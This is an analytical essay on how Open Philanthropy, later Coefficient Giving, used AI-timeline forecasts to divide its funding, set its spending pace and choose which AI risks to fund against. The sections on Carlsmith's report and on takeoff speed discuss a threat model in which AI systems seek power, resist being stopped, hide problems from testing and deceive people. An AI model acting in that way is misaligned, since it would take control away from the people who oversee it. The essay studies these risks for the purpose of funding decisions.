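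Other people reject the longtermist conclusion because they distrust radical conclusions drawn from speculation about the far future, which is widely thought to have a poor track record. A calculation dominated by a speculative number is not a fair answer to them, because it relies on the kind of reasoning they object to.

A forecast can still affect the split if the two sides agree on terms in advance. Open Philanthropy imagined a deal in which longtermist causes get more money if the risk of civilisation collapsing permanently within 100 years turns out to be above one level, and near-termist causes get more if it is below another. In an extreme case Cotra gave, three worldviews each start with a third of the money, and everyone then learns that the worst threat to humanity is an asteroid with a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting. It would seem unfair for the longtermists to keep their full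 third.

Such a deal needs a baseline for how much risk people should have expected before they looked into it, and nobody has a convincing way to set one. Cotra suggested allocating perhaps a quarter of the money through these agreements.

Someone who gives future generations no weight could also favor funding AI work if the risk were high enough. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, who have about 40 years left each. In the invented example, with a 10% chance of transformative AI, $1 billion saves about 3.2 million years of life on average, at about $310 per year. Bed nets are cheaper, at about $100 per year of life in Open Philanthropy's 2016 essay. With a 35% chance, the figure Cotra gave for 2036 in her 2022 update, the cost of AI work falls to about $90, slightly less than bed nets. These estimates rest on the made-up assumption that $1 billion removes 0.1%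 of the risk. If it removes a tenth as much, bed nets are much cheaper in both cases.

By early 2021 Open Philanthropy was relying less on the three broad worldviews. Cotra described a plan to consider perhaps 10 or 20 kinds of giving separately. Staff would estimate the cost-effectiveness of each in its own terms, then argue about qualities that are harder to measure, such as how soon a funder can see results and how easily it could fool itself. She doubted that her most and least longtermist colleagues would differ by more than about a factor of two on how much longtermist causes should get.

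### How the money was divided

In January 2018, Open Philanthropy thought it "reasonably likely" that it would recommend more than half of its available capital for longtermist giving. It cited the enormous potential value of the future and the lack of other donors. It also argued that if its views on transformative AI were correct, this was an unusually good time to influence the future. Open Philanthropy was therefore already using Karnofsky's 2016 forecast, which no one had yet tested, to help justify the largest share of its budget.

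Some of the other money did not depend on forecasts. Open Philanthropy expected to spend at least $50 million a year each on policy and scientific research for about five years, partly to gain experience in those fields. It also planned to set aside about 10% of its capital for "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. Karnofsky admitted he had no fully satisfying argument for this, but he felt that less than 1% would clearly be too little and more than 50% too much.

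In his review of 2019, Karnofsky again expected more than half of the money to go to longtermist work, though he also expected near-termist giving to rise significantly at some point. Berger (2023), in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*, reported that through 2022 roughly 70% of total funding had gone to global health and wellbeing, the new name for the near-termist side, and 30% to longtermist work. He said a shortage of good grants had been the main limit on longtermist funding.

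The two figures measure different things, because the earlier one was about all the capital Open Philanthropy would ever give away. For example, a funder with $10 billion might have spent $2 billion, 30% of it on longtermist causes. It could still give half of its total to those causes by devoting 55% of the remaining $8 billion to them. But as long as suitable grantees were scarce, a stronger case for funding AI work could not quickly raise spending on it. It could mainly justify more effort to find grantees and help new ones get started.

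In late 2022, Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided its funding. Its longtermist programmes could now use more money, and a sharp fall in its assets had made the trade-off more direct. Berger expected to have an updated "house view" by the end of 2023.

In March 2024, Berger announced that Open Philanthropy would aim to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks over the next few years, if it could find enough grants that met its standards. It kept the higher standards it had adopted after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. It cut its support for GiveWell's recommendations to $100 million a year, from $350 million in 2022, but planned to maintain or increase its other health and animal welfare programmes. Berger did not give a new percentage split.

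Two of his reasons had little to do with AI timelines. Open Philanthropy had fewer assets, so it had to raise its standard for grants. This affected health grants more because many had only just met the old standard. The collapse of FTX had also ended the Future Fund, a large donor to work on catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy had expected the fund to give tens of billions of dollars, and losing it more than halved the money the field was expected to have. If returns were logarithmic, the next dollar given to the field would do more than twice as much good.

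Berger's third reason was that work on AI's dangers had become more tractable, because governments had started to act on them, and few other philanthropists were funding it. Rapid progress had also led him to expect more transformative effects from AI. He did not cite the timelines reports when he explained this change of mind. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), he wrote that he had at first doubted AI work was as important or tractable as his colleagues thought, and that people with short timelines had since predicted events much better than he had.

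Open Philanthropy had meanwhile renamed its longtermist portfolio "Global Catastrophic Risks" because it saw AI and pandemics as near-term dangers as well as long-term ones. The new name made the case for funding AI depend less on a particular view of future generations.

Spending on AI then grew quickly. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reported that the organisation committed $168 million to AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its reasons for the increase included shorter timelines and the prospect of many new donors entering the field.

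Biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to $65 million in 2025, and AI received about 85% of the combined AI and biosecurity total in both years. The two causes together received roughly two-fifths of the more than $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. That share is above the 30% that all longtermist work had received through 2022 but below the half that Karnofsky had expected. Berger wrote in 2024 that he expected to revisit the division before the end of 2026.

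## How fast to spend

Once a funder has decided how much of its money should go to AI, it still has to decide when to spend it. GiveWell explained in 2015 that Tuna and Moskovitz planned to give away the vast majority of their wealth during their lifetimes and leave no endowment. A perpetual foundation can spend roughly what its investments earn each year, but their capital would have to run down eventually, so Open Philanthropy had to keep deciding how fast to spend it.

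For AI, how fast to spend depends partly on when transformative AI arrives. Safety research takes years, and it has to be done before developers build the systems it is meant to make safe. Money still unspent by then may do little to help.

Suppose a funder can grant a dollar today or invest it at a 5% return and grant it in ten years, when it will have grown to $1.63. Assume that a dollar granted later does as much good as one granted today, but that the saved money does no good if transformative AI arrives first. If the chance of AI arriving within the ten years is 10%, saving the dollar does 0.9 × 1.63 = 1.47 times as much good on average as granting it today, so the funder should save. If the chance is 50%, saving does only 0.5 × 1.63 = 0.81 times as much good, so the funder should give now. The two options are equal at about 39%.

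The quality of later grants matters just as much. These are the results for a saved dollar, compared with a dollar granted today:

| Chance of arriving too late | Later grants half as good | Equally good | Twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.73 | 1.47 | 2.93 |
| 50% | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.63 |

Even with a 50% chance of acting too late, a funder does better by saving if later grants are at least 23% better than current ones. They might be that much better if the field is young and has few people to fund, or if researchers will soon understand the dangers better. They might be worse, because other donors could fund the best projects first. Some grants, such as those to train researchers, are only useful if the funder makes them early.

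### Holding money in reserve

Open Philanthropy began cautiously, capping its yearly giving in 2015 and 2016 at 5% of available capital. It expected to raise the cap later, and it gave less than the cap allowed.

In his 2016 essay on giving now or later, Karnofsky argued that the money Open Philanthropy saved might eventually do much more good than it could through GiveWell's top charities at the time. He imagined four ways this could happen, each with an independent 10% chance of making the last dollar do five times as much good as a dollar given to those charities. The chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. Since 34% × 5 = 1.7, a saved dollar would do more good on average than one given to the charities, even if it did no good in the other cases.

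One of the four was that a cause such as AI risk would turn out to need billions of dollars. Karnofsky thought that transformative AI might look "more robustly imminent" in several years, and that by then there might be far more to fund than the few opportunities he had seen so far. In his reasoning, an earlier arrival date therefore made waiting more dangerous, but it was also a reason to hold money back for AI grants that did not exist yet.

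In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered whether to expand its near-termist budgets or save the money for longtermist work, which had fewer projects ready to fund. Karnofsky wrote in his review of that year that the organisation had decided "to err on the side of holding more money in reserve" for the time being. It kept most budgets where they were, and he warned that yearly giving might not rise significantly for several more years.

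Cotra still favoured saving in early 2021. When someone in her question-and-answer thread asked what she would do with $10 billion that Open Philanthropy was unlikely to do, she replied that there weren't $10 billion worth of opportunities she would be excited to fund at the time. She expected more and better ones in the medium term, so she thought it made sense to save the next dollar.

Her forecast fits that answer. She estimated a roughly 10% chance that someone could afford to train transformative AI within ten years, which is the lower of the two chances in the invented example. At 10%, saving is the better choice even if later grants are only as good as today's, and she expected them to be better.

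She did not want to postpone all spending. She speculated that her grantmaking colleagues would be keen to fund senior people who could mentor several newcomers, because that could lead to "exponential growth in the pool of people" working on the problem. Such grants help create the opportunities that a funder is saving for.

### A spending model, but not for AI

Open Philanthropy did build a formal model of how fast to spend, but for near-termist giving. In his review of 2020, Karnofsky credited it to Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta. It was a Monte Carlo model, which means that a computer repeatedly draws random values for the uncertain inputs and calculates how well different spending plans do across all the draws. Karnofsky (2020), in *2020 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, named four of the inputs:

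- how quickly grants get worse as the funder spends more in a single year
- how quickly opportunities get worse over time as the world improves
- how fast other donors increase their spending
- the expected return on investments

If grants get worse quickly as the funder spends more within a year, it should spread its spending over more years. If the world is improving or other donors are about to give more, it should spend sooner. High investment returns favour waiting. Karnofsky did not name the date of transformative AI as an input.

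In the model, a range of spending levels came out nearly equal, so no pace was clearly best. Tuna and Moskovitz preferred to spend faster, all else equal, so Open Philanthropy chose a round number at the top of the range, $100 million for GiveWell's recommendations. *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022* (Berger and Favaloro, 2022) gives a more general result: each year, Open Philanthropy should spend roughly 8–10% of the assets it has left for this kind of giving. Karnofsky had hoped to share the model in 2021, and Berger and Favaloro still hoped to publish it within the next year.

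Open Philanthropy does not seem to have published a comparable model for AI spending. Karnofsky (2023), in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, wrote that the ideal method would be to estimate how much good each grant does per dollar and compare it with what the last dollar would do. He had tried this and seen others try, but no attempt had produced recommendations he believed or understood well enough to follow over his informal judgment. He thought a useful version would take far more work, and he preferred to spend the time finding and evaluating grants.

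Outsiders did publish models of how fast to spend. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) assumes a single funder who controls all the money available for AI safety. Each year the funder buys some research and some influence over how AI develops, and invests the rest. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so early spending raises it a little, further spending raises it a lot, and after that the returns diminish.

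In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder should spend about 30% of its capital a year from 2022 to 2030 if making AI safe is moderately difficult and the median date for AGI is 2030. The rate falls to about 12% for a median of 2040 and 10% for 2050. If safety is very difficult, the rate is about 35% for 2030 but only 8% for 2040, probably because a funder with more time can save until it can afford to spend at the level where extra money helps most. Cook and Corlouer estimated that actual spending was at most 3%. They stressed that these results depend on their own guesses about the inputs. In most cases, the best plan was only 5–15% better than spending each year's investment returns.

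The Effective Altruism Forum post *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* presents a very different model, in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5% a year, even with an aggressive timeline. The author did not think the model was correct, but thought it "might still be correct in the ways that matter". For an early AI arrival date, the two models' best rates can differ by a factor of seven. A formal model would have helped Open Philanthropy only if the organization had good reasons to trust one set of assumptions over the other, so Karnofsky's reluctance to rely on such a model seems reasonable.

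### Would a different date change anything?

In Cotra's 2021 thread, a reader called Daniel, whose own median date for transformative AI was around 2032, wondered how useful it was to work on timelines. He suspected that even persuading everyone to move their median from 2050 to 2032 wouldn't matter much, because people mostly decide what to work on by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is and whether it suits them. But he also felt that people who were wrong by that much would probably make big strategic mistakes.

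Cotra agreed that many people's career choices might change surprisingly little. But she thought many others, especially those early in their careers, should change their plans substantially, and that the difference would affect Open Philanthropy's priorities.

Her reply is more convincing for how fast a funder spends than for an individual's career. Someone who already works on AI safety might keep the same job whichever date is right, but a funder can spend a little more or less each year. In the invented example, if the chance of arrival is the same every year, a median of 2050, seen from 2021, means about 2.4% a year, and a median of 2032 means about 6.1%. With a 5% return and later grants as good as current ones, saving is better as long as the yearly chance is below about 4.8%. The funder should therefore save if the median is 2050 and spend if it is 2032. The decision changes when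 the median is about 14 years away, which is how long money takes to double at 5%.

Research may not have been able to move anyone's median that far, however. Cotra distinguished disagreements about facts, disagreements about how to build a model, and differences in intuition about how much weight each consideration deserves. In her experience, most large and lasting disagreements about AI timelines came from intuition, and changing someone's mind often took a lot of time in person. She thought her main disagreements with Daniel were of this kind. For example, he put more weight on the possibility of a sudden jump in what AI could do.

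### The plan to triple giving

Open Philanthropy began to spend faster in 2021, when it had much more money. Berger (2021), in *2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities*, announced $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations that year and tentatively planned $500 million in each of the next two. He cited growth in the assets Open Philanthropy expected to give away and the many new opportunities GiveWell had found. Karnofsky and Berger, in *Our Progress in 2021 and Plans for 2022*, reported more than $400 million in total grants for 2021. They aimed to roughly double that in 2022 (about $800 million) and triple it by 2025 (about $1.2 billion). They did not mention AI timelines as a reason for the increase.

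Then the stock market fell. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy had lost about 40% of its available assets, and by the end of the year almost half. It cut its planned funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $500 million to $350 million.

Berger and Favaloro illustrated why a loss like this affects GiveWell's recommendations more than research grants. A bed net charity can use an extra $10 million almost as well as the previous $10 million, so many possible grants to it are close to the minimum standard. A research charity might do only a quarter as much good with its second $10 million as with its first, because there are few specialists to hire.

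Open Philanthropy still recommended over $650 million in 2022, its highest total up to then. But Berger reported that it no longer had a definite goal for 2024 or 2025.

In November 2022, after FTX collapsed and shares in Facebook's owner, Meta, fell, Karnofsky paused most new longtermist commitments. To set a new standard, his staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants of the previous 18 months and sorted them into tiers. They then considered how much it would cost to keep funding everything down to a given tier. Karnofsky estimated that about 55% of the money granted in those months would have met the new standard. He expected total longtermist funding to stay level or rise anyway, since there were now more good projects without another funder.

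Karnofsky estimated how much Open Philanthropy could spend each year if it wanted its longtermist capital to last 20 to 50 years. At a 5% return after inflation, spending 8% of the original capital each year would use it up in about 20 years, and spending 5.5% would use it up in about 50. The yearly budget differs little between those two horizons, but it would be much larger, about 13%, if the money were to be used up in ten years.

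The new policy left room for spending to roughly double before it reached the 20-year pace. That implies spending was then about 4% of capital a year, less than a 5% return would bring in. Yet only months earlier, Cotra had raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 to 35%. Even a fund on the full 20-year schedule would have about 46% of its original capital left in 2036. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and "pragmatic", and he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the available money over the next few years. That was a reason to leave room for more spending later, but only if enough time remained.

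### Speeding up in 2026

By 2026 the organisation was arguing for faster spending. That August, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and field-building, slightly more than in all of 2025.

The head of its AI and biosecurity grantmaking gave two main reasons. The first was that transformative AI might arrive within the next few years. This view drew on rapid progress in AI, including agents that write software, and on the revenue growth of the leading AI companies. The second was that many new donors might soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use that money well, so "resources received today are worth more than resources arriving in two years."

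Cotra had expected in 2021 that better opportunities would come later. Coefficient Giving now favoured giving sooner, because it thought waiting would waste time its grantees needed to grow and saw a greater chance than before of being too late. It did not publish a probability or a target rate of spending with this argument, so readers can't tell how much each reason contributed. The head of the programme remained uncertain about AI timelines and thought most of the work was worth doing even if AI took much longer.

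Coefficient Giving also changed its grantmaking so that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million towards an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. A new team plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams hedge across a range of possible arrival dates. Staff time is still the main limit on how much Coefficient Giving can do.

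Its largest funder, Good Ventures, is also "eager to accelerate" its giving, Berger wrote in his March 2026 annual letter for Coefficient Giving. The organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, not far short of the $1.2 billion implied by its abandoned plan.

Some people who take short timelines seriously conclude the opposite. In a 2026 podcast episode, Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson, who wrote the semi-informative priors report, discussed the case for holding most philanthropic money until AI is rapidly accelerating its own development. They thought investments might grow 10 to 100 times by then, and that AI workers could remove the hiring bottleneck. On this view, money can still do good after AGI arrives. If a dollar grows tenfold and later grants do as much good per dollar, saving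 does more good than spending now unless the chance of being too late is above 90%.

But other donors may own the same kinds of investments. If everyone's money grows tenfold and the returns to giving are logarithmic, ten dollars given later do only as much good as one dollar given now, and any chance of being too late makes giving now the better choice. The episode covered several objections, including crowding out by new money. MacAskill also worried that large-scale giving might depend on lessons people can learn only in sequence and in the real world, however much AI labour they can buy. If so, a funder that waits will have less time to learn them.

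## Which AI dangers to fund against

Around the end of 2020, with most of its timelines reports finished, the worldview investigations team turned from studying when transformative AI might arrive to studying what harm it might do. In his review of that year, Karnofsky wrote that the researchers were studying the risks "and what that means for today's priorities". Cotra was working on *threat models*, step-by-step accounts of how AI could lead to catastrophe.

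A funder can use a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive to judge how soon its grants have to produce results, but not to decide what they should pay for. Suppose two funders both expect transformative AI in 2036. One worries mainly that AI systems will pursue goals their developers didn't intend and take power from people. That funder would pay for *alignment* research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what their designers want, and for tests that catch dangerous behaviour before a company releases a system.

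The other funder worries mainly that a government or a small group will use AI to seize power. Alignment research does little to prevent this and could make it more likely, because a perfectly obedient system would obey the people carrying out the coup. This funder would pay for security against the theft of AI systems, and for laws on how armies and police may use them. Cotra later made a similar point about alignment, quoted in Open Philanthropy's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*: "it's not enough to ensure AI is good for the world."

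Some grants could help with both dangers, but others would reduce one while increasing the other. For example, helping a careful company stay ahead of its rivals might keep AI out of the wrong hands, but it might also speed up the race and leave less time for alignment research.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated how likely it was that AI systems would themselves take power and thereby cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He roughly defined such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces how well humanity's future could realistically go. He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He left out catastrophes in which people misuse AI.

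The systems he had in mind have three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And their models of the world are accurate enough to predict what they would gain from power over people.

Power is useful for almost any objective, so a capable system with the wrong objective would have a reason to seek power and to resist anyone who tried to stop it. Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where the contamination is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread.

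He divided the argument into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true:

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
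| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's calculation used a 65% probability for feasibility, which he based partly on the team's recent investigations at Open Philanthropy. His main doubt about incentives was that collections of specialised tools might do most of the work people want from AI, without any system that plans and understands power.

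He was less sure about alignment. He expected it to be very hard to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a developer only needs a system that behaves safely in the situations it meets, and the developer can limit those situations. He also expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release, unless a system hid them.

Carlsmith thought companies and governments would have strong reasons to prevent a trillion dollars in losses, roughly the damage of six Hurricane Katrinas, and that they would probably have warning from smaller failures first. But he was pessimistic about international coordination and expected less responsible developers to take risks that put pressure on everyone else. He thought it far from certain that humanity would lose control completely, even after such damage.

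In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives no new figures for the six premises, so it doesn't show which of those estimates had changed. He had described these numbers as unstable from the start. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever considerations he had in mind, and low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 1% to 40%. Like Karnofsky in 2016, he warned that the people he talked to most were heavily selected for worrying about AI.

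Cotra was more pessimistic, arguing in 2022 that an AI takeover was more likely than not if companies raced to train the most powerful systems they could by the most straightforward route, without specific countermeasures. In Carlsmith's original figures, the chance of catastrophe is about 10% once such systems are feasible and the incentives to build them are strong. Much of the gap may come from Cotra's assumption that companies take no specific countermeasures, because Carlsmith's lower estimate depends heavily on people taking precautions. If so, it makes sense for a funder to pay for those precautions.

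### Which premise matters most?

The estimate is the product of the premises' probabilities, so the premises with the lowest probabilities have the most room to raise it. These are the two at 40%, on the difficulty of alignment and on whether humanity loses control completely. If either were certain, the estimate would be 12.8%. Certainty that the technology will be feasible by 2070 would raise it only to 7.9%. More research on timelines could still have lowered the estimate a great deal, to 0.8% if it had put the chance of feasibility at 10% instead of 65%.

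The difficulty of alignment probably matters more than the table suggests, because it also affects the later premises. Carlsmith noted that if nobody has solved the technical problem, serious failures may continue even while society watches them get worse. If the alignment premise rose to 80%, and this raised the chance of a complete loss of control from 40% to 60%, the total would be about 15%, three times the original figure.

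Learning how hard alignment is might completely change a funder's plans. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Karnofsky (2022) wrote that if there were good arguments that alignment is very hard, funders could spend heavily on spreading those arguments and on getting companies and countries to cooperate. If there were good arguments that it isn't, they could instead speed up AI development in the countries and companies most likely to use it wisely. If alignment is in fact hard, speeding up development could make a catastrophe more likely.

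A change in the chance of losing control completely would affect grants differently. If society could probably contain a trillion-dollar failure, it would make sense to fund monitoring, emergency plans and international agreements to help contain it, but if containment were hopeless, nearly all the money should go to preventing the first large failure.

Carlsmith did not make recommendations like these. He explicitly did not address which interventions could lower the risk or how they compared with work on other problems. His report therefore gave Open Philanthropy an estimate of one danger, but not what that meant for current priorities, which the team had also set out to learn.

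### Does multiplying premises hide the risk?

Carlsmith shared *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* on the Effective Altruism Forum. In the comments, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety group, objected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate of such a catastrophe by 2070 was far too low. The estimate meant being about 95% confident that it would not happen. Bensinger suspected that the low figure was partly a result of Carlsmith's method.

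Critics call the problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any claim a very high probability, so an argument with more steps tends to get a lower overall probability. Six premises at 80% each give 26%, while ten give 11%, even if the longer list only splits the same argument into smaller steps.

It is also hard to imagine that the earlier premises have already come true. If AI systems had done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, people would have learned a lot about how hard alignment is and how badly governments were coping. They might think a complete loss of control much more likely than it seems today. The catastrophe could also happen even if a premise were false, for example if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive.

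The forecaster Eli Lifland raised a related concern in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that Carlsmith's framing leads readers to consider everything that has to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. He suggested they might give a higher estimate of the risk if they considered what has to go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely.

Carlsmith replied that a single overall guess has the opposite weakness, because it can hide that several things all have to happen. He also tried a version with only three premises: the systems are feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is 4.6%, close to the original. He admitted that this is a weak check, because he had deliberately kept his numbers consistent and was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

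He accepted that catastrophes outside the six premises made his figure a lower bound, and suggested adding a percentage point or two for them. In the forum discussion he said only that he didn't think the main missing scenarios made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, assigned his own probabilities to the premises without looking at Carlsmith's. He reported in the Alignment Newsletter that he got 3% and later adjusted it to about 4%. But he used the same six premises, so any bias they introduce would have affected his answer too.

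The objection is a good reason to distrust the 5% estimate. It is a weaker reason not to use the premises to decide what to fund, since a critic who thinks the total should be 50% can still say which premises Carlsmith got wrong. Carlsmith expected most disagreement to be about the premises, and he wanted people to argue about those.

### How much warning would there be?

Carlsmith's hope that society would learn from early failures depends on *takeoff speed*, which is how quickly AI goes from having large effects to surpassing people at nearly all work. If takeoff takes 20 years, governments and companies can see the dangers and respond, and a funder can save some of its money until it knows which responses work. If it takes one year, the funder has to rely mostly on existing plans and people it has already helped to train.

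In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could readily automate all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organisations could profitably make the necessary changes within a year if they made it a priority. World output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of it pays for labour, so AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year, an amount that would be hard to overlook.

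Davidson divided a distance by a speed. The distance is how much more "effective compute" developers need to train the more capable AI. Effective compute is the product of the three trends in Cotra's forecast: better algorithms, cheaper computation and higher spending. His best guess was that effective compute has to grow 10,000-fold, but anything from about 10-fold to 100-million-fold seemed plausible to him.

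In a simple version of the calculation, human investment alone increases effective compute about threefold each year, so the takeoff lasts about eight years. But AI that can do a fifth of the world's cognitive work can also do some of the work of designing better chips and algorithms, which brings the next advance sooner. Davidson's full model includes this feedback and some bottlenecks that slow progress. With his best-guess inputs, the takeoff lasted about five years. When he ran the model many times with inputs drawn from the ranges he considered plausible, the median was about three years.

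His personal estimate also had a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than about four months and a 10% chance of more than 20 years. He thought AI would probably take less than another year to go from matching human professionals to far surpassing them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, the blogger Scott Alexander compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is gradual at every point but still too dangerous to ski down.

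Suppose a funder waits until AI could automate 20% of cognitive work, then starts a five-year programme to train safety researchers. By Davidson's median estimate, the researchers would finish training two years after AI could automate all cognitive work, including their own. The funder would therefore have to pay for training earlier. Waiting is more reasonable for grants that can take effect within months, such as paying experienced people to test a new system.

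Davidson also found that takeoff is likely to be faster if human-level AI is easier to build. Developers then need to make less progress during takeoff, and they start it using only a small share of the world's AI chips, so they can speed up by buying more. A funder who expects human-level AI early should therefore also expect less warning, which strengthens the case for preparing now.

Like Cotra's forecast, the model assumes that developers will scale up and improve existing methods. It leaves out shortages of data and delays in putting AI to use. It also can't predict when AI will become better than people at persuasion or deception, which matters a great deal in Carlsmith's threat model. Its answer depends largely on the 10,000-fold gap, a guess that Davidson thought the evidence supported only weakly.

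### Not knowing which goals help

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, had to make grants while questions like these were unresolved. AI governance covers the laws, policies, norms and institutions that affect how AI turns out. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he wrote that since about 2015 the organisation had struggled to find enough good grants in this field to spend as quickly as it wanted.

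One reason was that very few people were both longtermists and suited to the work. He estimated the world had only a few thousand longtermists. Open Philanthropy could fund other people, and most of its governance grants did. But to do that well, it had to know what it wanted them to achieve, and it lacked the "strategic clarity" to tell which intermediate goals were worth pursuing. An intermediate goal is something a grantee can work towards now, such as a new regulation, that they hope will eventually make a catastrophe less likely.

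Muehlhauser often couldn't tell whether a goal would do good or harm, let alone how much. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field, and they did not agree on whether faster AI progress makes an existential catastrophe more or less likely. If anything, he thought they agreed less than they had a few years earlier. He found this uncertainty worse in AI than in work on pandemics.

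Research into whether a policy would reduce or increase a risk can make funding more effective. Suppose a policy has a 60% chance of reducing the risk by one unit and a 40% chance of increasing it by one unit. Funding it would reduce the risk by 0.2 units on average. If research could first show for certain which effect the policy would have, a funder could pay for it only when it helps, and the average reduction would be 0.6 units, three times as much.

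Such research was hard to fund because Muehlhauser found it difficult to define projects that could clarify these goals and that people without a longtermist perspective could carry out. Meanwhile, Open Philanthropy funded the few goals it thought were clearly good, including certain lines of alignment research. It also paid for scholarships and career advice, and supported people and organisations that might later influence how the world handles transformative AI. This funding can be useful even before anyone knows which policies to support, as long as the recipients make good decisions later.

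Muehlhauser advised individuals to do something similar and build credibility for an "AI crunch time", a period when the most important decisions might be made. He guessed that if this period came before 2100, it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last 2 to 15 years.

In *Tips for conducting worldview investigations*, Muehlhauser called such investigations an important way to improve strategic clarity. In his more cautious 2021 essay, he listed the team's timelines reports among the research he had found especially informative, but thought recent work had added only "small amounts" of clarity. Several people, including him, had spent years on the problem, and it still wasn't much clearer which goals were reliably good.

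### Questions that could direct money

Karnofsky's 2022 essay listed the questions he thought most important and most likely to affect what funders and others do. Besides asking about the difficulty of alignment and the speed of takeoff, he asked which experiments could show how hard alignment is and what research result would deserve a $1 billion prize. Good answers could turn a general wish to fund AI safety into specific projects. He thought longtermist funders would be excited to offer a well-designed prize, but someone first had to work out what it should reward.

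Karnofsky also asked political questions, such as how much better or worse it would be if one country or company developed transformative AI before another, or if it arrived five years later. He guessed that a funder confident that one of these outcomes was good could productively spend billions of dollars making it more likely. Davidson and Carlsmith had tried to model some of these questions in a spreadsheet, but the spreadsheet was too fragile to rely on for major decisions, so they looked for conclusions that held up under many assumptions.

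He also included a question about investments. Longtermist funders together had tens of billions of dollars, so earning one extra percentage point a year could be worth more than $1 billion over a decade. For example, a funder might buy shares that would do well if AI advanced quickly, so that it had more money in the situation where money was needed most.

Karnofsky estimated that fewer than 20 people worldwide were working full-time on questions like these. He expected to have relatively few well-aimed ways to spend money on making transformative AI go well until there was more progress on them.

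## Why the research was done by staff and not commissioned

Open Philanthropy usually pays other people to do research. In its 2019 plan for worldview investigations, Karnofsky allowed for reports by contractors or grantees. A year later, Open Philanthropy's own researchers were writing the three drafts in progress.

Karnofsky did not explain in his yearly reviews why staff did the research instead of commissioning it. The closest thing to a reason from the time is his explanation in the 2019 review of why the work was so hard. The other reasons come from what he, Muehlhauser and Cotra wrote or said between 2021 and 2025, when most of the timelines reports were already out. They may be good reasons, but they are weaker evidence of what anyone was thinking in 2019.

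Open Philanthropy may also have used staff simply because it already employed them. It had just hired five full-time researchers, whom Karnofsky described as "a long-term investment in our future", and it may have given them the work without first seriously comparing staff with contractors.

### Questions that belong to no single field

In the review of 2019, Karnofsky wrote that most of the key questions drew on several fields "while not matching the focus and methodology of any one field". An analyst had to learn several large literatures without becoming an expert in any, and spend a lot of time getting feedback from people who were. The analyst also had to keep deciding which parts of the question to study thoroughly and which to cover quickly.

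Carlsmith's report on the brain, for example, drew on neuroscience, computer engineering and physics. In January 2020, Open Philanthropy published pages on two of the experts he consulted: Stephen Baccus, a Stanford neurobiology professor, and Michael Frank, who works on the physical limits of computing at Sandia National Laboratory. Each could check part of the argument but was not an obvious choice to write the whole report.

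Open Philanthropy did commission research when a question fell within an established field. It paid David Humbird, a chemical engineer, to study whether companies could grow meat from cells cheaply enough, and in large enough amounts, to compete with ordinary meat. Process engineers estimate factory running costs as part of their job, so it made sense to ask one.

No profession specializes in forecasting transformative AI. In a later essay, *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky discussed why there was no robust expert consensus on the subject. People who build AI systems know a lot about how current ones work, but not necessarily how much computation a brain does or how much companies will spend on training in 2035.

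The question spans several literatures, which is a good reason not to hand it to one specialist. That is a much weaker reason to use staff, because a generalist at a university or a contractor working alone can also read several literatures. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, and Cotra, who had studied computer science, could have done the same reading with a grant.
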